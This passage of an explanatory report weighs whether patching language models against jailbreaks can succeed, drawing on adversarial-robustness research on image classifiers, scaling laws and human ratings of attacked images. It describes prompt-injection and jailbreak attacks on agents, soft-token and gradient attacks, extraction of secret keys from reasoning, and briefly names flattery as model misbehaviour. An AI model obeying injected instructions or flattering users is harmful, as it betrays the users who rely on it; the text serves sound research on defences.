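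The premises make it likely that some failures will remain. For chatbots that accept pictures, this conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed fourth premise, because nobody has yet built a network that withstands small changes to every image. For text-only chatbots, it requires a weak form of that premise, since one surviving failure is enough. Most of these researchers accept at least this conclusion. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, for instance, judge that alignment methods that ignore deliberately optimised inputs are unlikely to eliminate the risk.

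The image record alone does not rule out worst-case assurance, since certified methods have provided it for some images. The case against it for language models rests mainly on problems with definitions and tests. A proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove, which nobody has for "harmful", and surviving a test is weak evidence when the attacks are known to miss failures. These problems show that patching cannot provide worst-case assurance at present. Showing that it never will would require showing that better definitions and stronger attacks are unattainable, which Rando and colleagues do not attempt. Their claim is also about the present. They write in *Position* that researchers may have made progress against average-case failures but have "barely improved" worst-case robustness, and that most models still produce harmful text under attack.

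The lack of assurance matters more for some systems than for others. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues note that some alignment researchers expect advanced models to pose a risk to human existence, in which case a single failure could be devastating. FAR AI is more worried about the helper models used in training, and argues that a main system that is aligned but vulnerable to attack would not necessarily be dangerous.

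The premises don't imply that patching is useless, and adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on images from zero to about 74%. Some of the rhetoric does suggest that patching is useless, including the subtitle of *Position* and Carlini's warning that alignment researchers could end up in ten years "with having nothing to show for it". But on *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini called an accuracy under attack of 50 to 70% good and "much bigger than 0". In his 2022 slides, he answered the question of whether the field has made zero progress with "Obviously not". Rando and colleagues also accept that the layered defences companies now use have clearly protected users, although they worry that such systems are too complex and secretive to test properly. They would like researchers to work on narrower problems with exact definitions, which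 would make little sense if they thought progress was impossible.

Zou and colleagues come closest to rejecting patching altogether. They point out that developers almost never use the best image defences in practice, because these take a lot of computation, make the model worse at its ordinary task and usually stop only a narrow class of attacks. They see this as a reason to consider "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to repairing a model after it has learned to produce harmful content. Their objection about ordinary performance is now somewhat weaker, because the best CIFAR-10 network loses only about one point of clean accuracy.

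Zou and colleagues' own results are also less discouraging than that recommendation. According to a summary on their project page, companies can often patch handmade tricks easily. In their experiments, attacks developed on other models worked on 86.6% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They caution that the gap may partly reflect how they built the attacks, because one of the models they used, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They add that a separate filter may have protected Claude. They leave open whether repeated adversarial training would eventually make a language model resistant to such attacks without making it less capable.

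## The argument that image results do not carry over to language models

The best-case argument treats image perturbations as the easier problem. Critics agree that these perturbations are easier to specify, but argue that a CIFAR-10 classifier otherwise faces a harder task than a chatbot and has fewer ways of handling it. If they are right, the images that remain vulnerable are evidence more about image classification than about patching. Rando and colleagues answer several of these objections in an appendix, and other researchers defend parts of the critics' argument elsewhere.

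The table compares the two settings. Every difference in it favours language models to some extent, but usually with a condition attached.

| Difference | Image benchmark | Language model | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Depends on the picture | Some outputs are wrong in any context | Favours language models, but only for those outputs |
| Refusing | Must give a label every time | Can decline | Favours language models, at the price of refusing some harmless requests |
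| Attacker's access | Reads the weights | Often only a chat window | Slightly favours language models, though attackers succeed without the weights |
| Training data | 50,000 small images | Much of the internet | May favour language models, but more data has not closed the image gap |
| Reasoning | None | Can reason before answering | Favours language models where the rule is exact, and much less where it is vague |
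| Outside filters | None | Can check requests and answers | Favours language models in practice, but makes testing harder |
| Updates | Fixed before the test | Developer can repair it after an incident | Favours language models if the first failure is tolerable |
| Attackers | Always present | Absent from much misbehaviour | Favours language models if rare failures are tolerable |

### Why the image benchmark is harder than it looks

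A classifier's right answer depends on its input. Rando and colleagues use the example of guacamole. A classifier should give that label to a picture of guacamole and never to a picture of a cat, so no label is wrong in itself. A classifier f therefore fails on an image x with correct label y if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{for some } \delta \in S.$$

Carlini and colleagues defined failure for a chatbot without mentioning a correct answer. If Gen(X) is the text that a model generates from a prompt X, the model fails if

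$$\mathrm{isToxic}(\mathrm{Gen}(X)) = \text{true} \quad \text{for some } X.$$

Here isToxic is a function that flags forbidden text. In their experiments, it simply searched the text for words on a list.

The second condition is easy to avoid for language models. A model that refuses every request never fails, and its developer can then try to restore helpfulness without reintroducing the failures. Image classification has no such starting point. Perturbations can't change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same label, but that classifier is right about only one CIFAR-10 image in ten.

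The benchmark also requires the classifier to choose an answer, even when a picture looks half like a cat and half like a dog, and gives no credit for declining. A chatbot can decline, but the developer then has a new boundary to defend, because an attacker only has to push the model from refusing to complying. Image researchers have tried something similar with programs that detect altered pictures, and Rando and colleagues note that newer attacks defeated those programs too.

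On RobustBench, the attacker has the network's weights, but the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep theirs secret. Secrecy makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. The agents ran on 22 models, whose identities the organisers hid. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts through a chat interface, got an agent to break its rules more than 60,000 times, and succeeded against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the others.

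Robustness may also need more training images than CIFAR-10 contains. Adding synthetic images has not been enough, but the program that generated them had itself learned from CIFAR-10. Results on ImageNet are a little more encouraging. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a 2024 network with 71% robust accuracy at the usual limit, almost nine points above the best figure in Bunzel's survey. Its developers trained it on about five billion examples, and attacks still succeeded on many test images.

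### Outputs that are wrong in any context

Some outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, seem wrong whatever the user says. Three of the researchers behind the 2023 attack on chatbots later helped build a defence on this idea. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers only need to cover a "well defined set" of harmful outputs, rather than find every input that could trigger one. The method retrains a model on examples of harmful text, so that the internal signals that used to produce such text lead to nonsense or a refusal instead. It also trains the model on ordinary examples to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

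*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) describes robustness in standalone image recognition as an open challenge, but claims that its method lets a chatbot that accepts images withstand PGD attacks on the pixels with almost no loss of ordinary ability. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon broke the text-only versions on every test request, though with an attack they call unrealistically strong against proprietary models.

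Zou and colleagues also argue that a chatbot produces its answer in many steps, and that an attacker has to keep control through all of them. The need for continued control is doubtful for ordinary chatbots, because Carlini and colleagues found that once a reply had begun with harmful text, the model kept producing it without further help from the attacker. Circuit breakers are meant to interrupt this kind of continuation.

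Rando and colleagues mainly reply that harmful knowledge can take many forms. A user can split a harmful request into innocent questions, get an honest answer to each and put the answers together. None of the answers belongs on a list of forbidden outputs, because each would be appropriate for a student or a safety inspector. Blocking them all would block legitimate uses too, but a developer who allows them has only stopped users from getting the harmful information by asking for it directly.

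A model may detect a harmful aim that is split across several questions if they all appear in one conversation. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which a model could infer a harmful aim only by combining information scattered through its input. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. But if a user asks each question in a separate conversation, the model cannot detect the aim this way, because its input never contains all the pieces.

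Many other failures depend on context just as image labels do. One agent in the 2025 competition was a shopping assistant that had been told its user was 14, and attackers tried to make it buy a gun. The same purchase might be legal for an adult, so the assistant had to take the user's age into account. Prompt injection raises the same difficulty, because an assistant should send an email its user requests but not one requested in a stranger's hidden instruction. The "any context" advantage applies to some kinds of content, but not to most of the actions that developers now let models take.

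### Spending more computation on reasoning

An ordinary classifier does a fixed amount of computation on each image. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can decide how much reasoning to allow. To test whether more reasoning makes a model harder to attack, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied the amount done by two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what the attacks would be like, which mattered to their case because adversarial training requires a known perturbation set.

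Most of the tasks had exact rules. In one group, the prompt contained a maths problem, a block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker could write almost anything in the block, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the block with examples of the answer the attacker wanted. For others, a second model wrote the text, received a description of how the text had failed, and tried again up to 25 times.

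Attackers succeeded more often when they put in more effort, but at a given level of effort their success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers saw the same pattern when they hid instructions in web pages that the model had to read. They also tried 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, on 60 prohibited requests. Even the worst tenth of the answers became safer with more reasoning.

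Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between averaged around 16, so the improvement was not steady. The averages are rough because the testers collected only 20 successful prompts at each level.

More reasoning did little to stop attacks when the rule was vague. Zaremba and colleagues let an automated attacker reword harmful requests freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. In one case, it turned a question about concealing a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. The researchers attribute this result to the scoring, because a helpful answer to the new question may not break any policy. The criticism is fair, but the attacker still obtained information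 relevant to the original request, much as it would by asking a series of innocent questions.

Attackers with access to the weights also kept an advantage. They could use soft tokens in place of words. Soft tokens are lists of numbers that a program can adjust with a gradient, as PGD adjusts pixels. Extra reasoning helped against restricted versions of this attack, but the attack succeeded almost every time when it used enough unrestricted soft tokens.

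Two further weaknesses came from reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, although o1-preview was more resistant. At most settings, attacks also worked more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

More reasoning helped only a little against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. The images had a perturbation limit of 16/255 and had been designed to fool a different model, Google's Bard.

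The same remedy nearly eliminated some text attacks but barely affected attacks on pixels, which seems to support the critics. But the attacks also differed in how they were found. A gradient search produced the altered images, whereas most of the text attacks did not use gradients. The one text attack that did use them also remained effective, so the strength of the search may matter more than whether the input is an image.

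McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help only if the model still understands the altered input well enough to follow its instructions. They used PGD to attack three chatbots that accept pictures, and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is doing worse. Adding an instruction to ignore any text in the picture raised the loss after 100 steps from 13.5 to 21.2 for the chatbot with the most adversarial training, but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 for the one with none. At least for pictures, extra computation when answering seems to build on adversarial training and cannot replace it.

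In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open-source reasoning models with budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They cut the reasoning off when a model reached its budget and added the word "Wait" if it stopped early. One model, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35% of prompt injections with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. Resistance to plainly harmful requests hardly changed, as in the OpenAI study.

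Longer reasoning can even be a liability if attackers are able to read it. Suppose that each reasoning token has at least a probability p of revealing something the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues show that the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^{L}.$$

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one of their tests, attackers tried to extract a secret key from the model's instructions. When the researchers counted leaks in the reasoning itself, one model's robustness fell by roughly 60% as the reasoning budget grew. Many companies hide the reasoning from users, but participants in another competition extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini.

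Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether models use their reasoning to decide on refusals at all. For each of four open-weight models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal signals at the first reasoning token. The classifiers predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with balanced accuracies of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Switching reasoning on left the model's usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer in general, and the fourth refused more.

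Evidence from the 2025 competition is inconclusive. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

Together, the studies suggest that reasoning helps a model follow a clear instruction or work out a hidden aim, but helps much less when it is hard to decide what the rule forbids. Zaremba and colleagues accept a similar limit. They write that to behave safely under attack, a model must be able to tell instructions from data, a rule must exist, and the model must know the rule and apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim to have improved only the last of these.

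The best evidence that language models have an advantage comes from tasks with exact rules, and the advantage shrinks as the rules become vaguer. This limit is a problem for critics of the best-case argument because it is roughly what one would expect from the argument's fourth premise.

### Filters, updates and ordinary users

A company can pair a language model with separate programs that check requests and answers, whereas RobustBench scores a classifier on its own. If a model and a filter each missed one attack in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get past both. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because an attacker can look for a prompt that defeats both at once. Rando and colleagues also warn that in other areas of security, preventing researchers from examining a system has led to serious breaches.

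Developers can also repair a chatbot after release, whereas a classifier on a leaderboard does not change while people attack it. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because adversarial training already includes millions of repairs before the test begins. Still, repairs after release let the developer use information about what real attackers try, and they force those attackers to find something new.

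Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole. Patching failures as they appear may be good enough when a failure means a rude answer. It is much less reassuring if the first failure could do serious harm. An update also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Much misbehaviour, such as flattery, occurs without an attacker searching for the worst possible prompt. For these failures, the closest comparison in image classification is clean accuracy, which is nearly perfect for the best CIFAR-10 classifiers. Patching may therefore work better in ordinary use than the record on robust accuracy suggests, especially if the aim is to make failures rare rather than eliminate them.

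Carlini and colleagues argue that worst cases can be worth studying even without an attacker. Their example is a self-driving car, whose resilience to the worst conditions matters even if nobody is trying to make it crash. Honest users can also encounter attackers without knowing it, through prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which these attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

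## Why more data and computing power have not closed the gap

Both sides accept that image classifiers are still vulnerable, but they disagree about the cause. If the cause is too little data and computing power, the classifiers' record is weak evidence about language models, whose developers have far more of both. But more of either may not remove the vulnerability if it comes from how neural networks divide up the space of possible inputs.

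### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's performance to the resources spent on it. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and used image generators of varying quality. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their formula is

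$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

L is the loss on test images, counting both the unaltered and the attacked versions. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A bigger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Neither change reduces the constant 0.48.

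A second fit converts loss, L, into robust accuracy, which is roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496L. With unlimited weights and images, L falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy reaches 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90%. Poorer images raise the minimum loss to about 0.56 even for the best generators in the study, so unlimited training on their images would stop at about 84% robust accuracy.

The formula can also show where the record network loses accuracy. That network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With the adjustment for image quality, the formula gives a loss of 0.70 and a robust accuracy of 73.6%, close to the 73.71% the network scored under AutoAttack. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

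| Source of the loss | Loss | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Floor that no resources remove | 0.48 | 10 |
| Imperfect synthetic images | 0.08 | 6 |
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4 |
| Limited number of images | 0.08 | 6 |

By this estimate, a shortage of resources accounts for about 16 of the 26 missing points. According to a small human study, the other ten come largely from altered images that people also misread.

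Recovering the 16 points would take an extremely large amount of computation. Training one of these classifiers takes about 7,822 × N × D basic arithmetic operations (FLOPs), whereas the usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counting tokens. Part of the difference comes from the PGD attacks, and most of the rest is because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture.

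The record run used a little over 10^21 FLOPs. With perfect images and the best split between weights and images, the formula gives 78% robust accuracy for 10^21 FLOPs, 84% for 10^24, 87% for 10^27 and 89% for 10^30. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This estimate is loose, because the formula levels off slightly below their figure for human accuracy, 90.46%, and is already almost flat around 10^30 FLOPs.

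The plateau is uncertain too. A version of the formula fitted to more of the data has a floor of 0.52, or about 87% after the same conversion. Both versions extrapolate from runs that used around a billionth of 10^30 FLOPs. All the networks also shared one basic design, so a different design or training procedure might have a different floor.

### What a thousandfold increase buys

Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a gloomier result a few months earlier. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, picked the best one at each level of computation, and fitted

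$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha},$$

with C = 50.86 and α = 0.01. A thousandfold increase in computation multiplies accuracy by 1000^0.01, or about 1.07. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 60.14%, so a thousand times the computation would bring it to about 64.4%, a gain of four points. Because they give α to only two decimal places, the gain could be anywhere from two points to nearly seven. At the stated value, getting from 60% to 90% would take more than 10^17 times as much computation.

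The later record gives a rough test of this forecast. Judging by the network sizes and training schedules in the two papers, the record run used about 34 times as much computation as the largest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their formula predicts about 62% for that much computation, but the record network reached 73.71%.

Some of the difference reflects a lower starting point. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated a published training recipe, their network scored 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, and they never found out why. Data is probably a more important reason, since they used at most one million synthetic images, compared with 300 million for the record. They found that extra images made additional computation more useful, and they recommended research on generating more. Their four-point figure is therefore a fair guide to what more computation achieves with much the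 same data, but it is too pessimistic when the data grow as well.

With perfect images, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a gain of nearly seven points for the first thousandfold increase beyond 10^21 FLOPs, three for the second and little more than one for the third. The two studies disagree about how much more scaling can help, but both imply that closing the gap this way would take a very large amount of computing power.

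### Why robustness takes more examples

Resisting attacks can require far more training examples than ordinary classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a problem much simpler than recognising photographs.

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class scatter around a centre μ and inputs from the other around −μ. Each entry of μ is about 1 in size, and the random noise in each entry has size σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A classifier can multiply a single labelled example entry by entry with a new input and add up the results. The signal adds up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels. One example is therefore enough for an error rate of 1% or less.

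An attacker who can shift every entry by ε undoes this. The attacker moves each entry against the sign of the template, which lowers the total by ε times the sum of the template's absolute values. With a single example, the template is mostly noise, so that sum is about σd. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the template by √n. The attack fails once εσd/√n is well below d, which requires roughly

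$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

For a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can reduce this requirement by much. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any learned classifier is close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

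For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and 55 times the 50,000 training images is 2.8 million. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the proof leaves its constants unspecified and photographs don't follow this simple pattern. The record network was trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images, about a hundred times that many, and a gap remained. Either synthetic images are much less useful for training than real ones, or a shortage of examples is only part of the problem.

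The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every entry is either +1 or −1. A classifier that rounds each entry to the nearer of the two values erases any small shift, so it needs no more examples than it would without an attacker. They suggest that this helps explain the success of adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Networks reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their network resisted attacks on almost all its training images but only 47% of the test images.

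Part of that difference comes from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images after it has begun to fall on the test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that a CIFAR-10 network's test error under attack fell to 43.2% partway through training, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Ordinary training rarely overfits in this way, and the usual remedies for overfitting worked no better than stopping early. When Rice and colleagues stopped the 2017 PGD method at its best point, it matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, so much of the apparent progress from newer losses came from when training was stopped. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is much milder when perturbations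 are limited to 2/255 than when they are limited to 8/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* claims to eliminate the problem with a different training objective, but *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

However, robust overfitting cannot easily explain the plateau near 90%. In the runs they used to derive their formula, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the network almost every synthetic image only once, so it had little chance to memorise individual images.

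Networks may also be too small. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) examines how many weights a network needs to fit noisy training data closely and smoothly, so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. For a broad class of data, fitting n examples with d values each takes about n weights, and fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. If a network with p weights fits the data closely, the steepest slope of its output is at least on the order of √(nd/p).

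For the original CIFAR-10 training set, n × d is about 150 million, and the record network has more than twice that many weights. Including its 300 million synthetic images raises the requirement to nearly a trillion weights. But the theorem covers only networks that fit even the noise in their training data, and a network that saw each synthetic image only once or twice probably does not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) adds that for data in general, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. The theorem is a reason to expect larger networks to help, as they do, but it is little help in estimating how far today's networks fall short.

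### How many images a network is sure about

The geometric explanation starts with images that nobody would put in a test set. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random coloured noise and adjusting it along the gradient that raised the network's confidence in "cat" until that confidence passed 90%.

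They then estimated how many independent directions the samples spread out in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the main directions of spread:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The first measure equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and tends to underestimate large values. It was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

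Volume generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the network confidently classifies vastly more images than people would. Most of the "cats" that the researchers sampled look like static. If the set of such "cats" fills nearly all of image space, some part of it lies close to any photograph, and an attacker can reach it with a small change.

Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, in which the expected squared distance from a random image to a d-dimensional set is at least (D − d)/6, where D is the total number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, this distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the set has full dimension. The usual limit of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model explains why higher-dimensional sets are closer but not why they are close enough to attack. However, the distances Salvatore and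 colleagues measured in real networks do fall towards zero.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the sets of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and lay further from random images. Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs. A few of their samples were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer, but only in the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced only noise.

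The striking correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears. The samples started as random noise, which already spreads in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify the noise as a cat, the finished sample is still almost pure noise and the measured dimension is bound to be high. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily small changes fool the network. Robust networks are also generally less confident, typically at 60 to 70% on test images they label correctly, so a 90% threshold selects a more exclusive set for them than for ordinary networks. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to shrink these sets directly, which would be the best test of whether doing so makes a network robust.

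The geometric account is also compatible with a shortage of data and computing power. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that synthetic images help because they bring a network's representation of a class closer to the real images. On that view, adversarial training is already reducing the excess dimensions, at the slow rate measured by the scaling laws.

### What the explanations predict for language models

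Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10^22 FLOPs to train, nearly 30 times as many as the record classifier. But most of a language model's training compute goes to ordinary text, while the image formula counts training examples that a program has attacked. If resources are the main constraint, training language models on more attacks should bring steady but diminishing gains, provided that developers can find enough attacks. This reasoning does not extend to training on more ordinary text.

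Training image models on far more ordinary images seems to bring only modest gains in robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks had no norm limit and included coloured masks, blurring and changes of artistic style. Each tenfold increase in data went with a fall of about three percentage points in the attacks' success rate, a trend that runs from 36% for the smallest collections to 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of about 13 points, although the larger models also tended to have more data. Careful data selection seemed to matter too, as the best model, DINOv2-G, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images.

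CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a massive collection of captioned pictures, is stronger evidence against the view that scale will be enough, because its more varied data did not teach it to reject static. When Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. The ratio was about the same when they replaced the phrase with a string of random letters.

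The sample-complexity result is harder to apply to text, because its attacker shifts every number in the input slightly and a text attacker cannot. Its prediction is clearer for chatbots that accept images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388, compared with 55 for CIFAR-10, and robustness could need about seven times as much extra data. Robust overfitting suggests a different danger, which would also apply to text. Training repeatedly on a small set of known attacks may make a model better at resisting those attacks but worse at resisting new ones.

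The geometric explanation is the least encouraging. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any next word, exponentially many strings of gibberish would lead a language model to predict it with high probability. They did not measure this, but *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) offers some support. It reports that each bit (one yes-or-no choice) of input an attacker controls can determine about one bit of output, which implies that models are vulnerable when attackers control much more input than the output they want to force.

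By that measure, a CIFAR-10 classifier is highly vulnerable. An attacker controls about 12,600 bits through the allowed changes to one image and needs just over three to determine which of ten labels the classifier outputs. A token chosen from 100,000 carries about 17 bits, so an attacker who adds 20 tokens to a chatbot request controls about 330. Forcing a nine-token opening such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" takes up to 150 bits, or fewer if the model is already likely to comply. Short text attacks should therefore be much easier to resist than pixel attacks. The defender's advantage with text shrinks as prompts get longer, and it disappears if the chatbot accepts images, because a 224-by-224 image with the same pixel limit gives the attacker about 600,000 bits.

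## Test images that people also misread

Robust accuracy is a fair measure of a network only if no allowed change alters what a person sees. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) mentions a common belief in the field that people are perfectly robust and accurate classifiers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) makes the milder claim that people are usually both. If people could still recognize every altered image, the 26% of CIFAR-10 images that fool the best network would all count as the network's errors. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people those images to check whether they could recognize them.

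### A human check of 2,629 failures

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these images, choosing one of the ten classes and rating their confidence as high or low. They then labelled the unaltered originals. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning that people could no longer see the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In these images, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to pictures of something else. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

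On average, the three people correctly labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. That makes 9,046 correct answers out of 10,000, or 90.46%, which is close to the plateau their scaling law predicts. By the same calculation, GPT-4 scores 85.31%. Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test.

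| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 7,371 correct (73.71%) | 7,371 correct (79.49%) |
| Average person | 9,046 correct (90.46%) | about 8,945 correct (96.46%) |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and leaves the difference between them at about 17. The invalid images therefore inflate the network's shortfall, but they account for only seven of the 26 points between its score and a perfect one. The other 19 come from images whose label still fits.

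The 96.46% slightly overstates human accuracy because the rule discards images that most raters got wrong. This doesn't explain the 17-point difference, which is almost the same when all images are included.

Some of the human errors also had nothing to do with the attack. The raters' accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the originals. The originals were already difficult, and the network misclassifies about 630 of them without any attack. Ordinary difficulty probably accounts for three or four of the nine and a half points that people lose.

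There were only three raters, all of whom belonged to the team and presumably knew the study's aims. They had no special training in the task. A different rule for validity would also have given a different count. The attack was designed to fool the network, not the raters, and an attacker who could compute gradients through a person's visual system would surely find images that misled people more often. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe the human scores as a measure of how visible the correct class remains, not of how people would do under attack. Visibility is the relevant measure for judging the benchmark, because it is fair to expect a network to classify a picture that people can still read.

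Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the benchmark. But their list of 727 may not apply to other networks, because AutoAttack tailors its changes to the network it is attacking. A fair correction would probably need new human ratings for each network.

### Why robust networks produce misleading images

People are much more likely to misread an altered image if the attack targeted a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 online raters altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, and the researchers limited the ℓ2 length of the changes. Attacks on an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but attacks on a network trained to resist changes of length 3 were far more effective.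 When these attacks made changes of length 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph.

The attacker could even steer raters toward a chosen wrong category, which they picked 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attacker can change those patterns without changing the visible object. Adversarial training makes a network rely on them less, so the attacker has to alter features that people also use to change the network's answer. If so, the share of failures that are invalid should grow as networks improve.

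The 90% figure does not apply to the standard benchmarks. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in such a photograph, moves each value by about 20/255. The ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows a length of only about 6. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed a change about twice as large to make as many mistakes as a comparable network.

Little human evidence exists at the CIFAR limit of 8/255 besides the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two altered images with a short list of possible classes. Like the network, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This shows that people can make the same mistakes as the network, but two images are too few to estimate how often they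 do.

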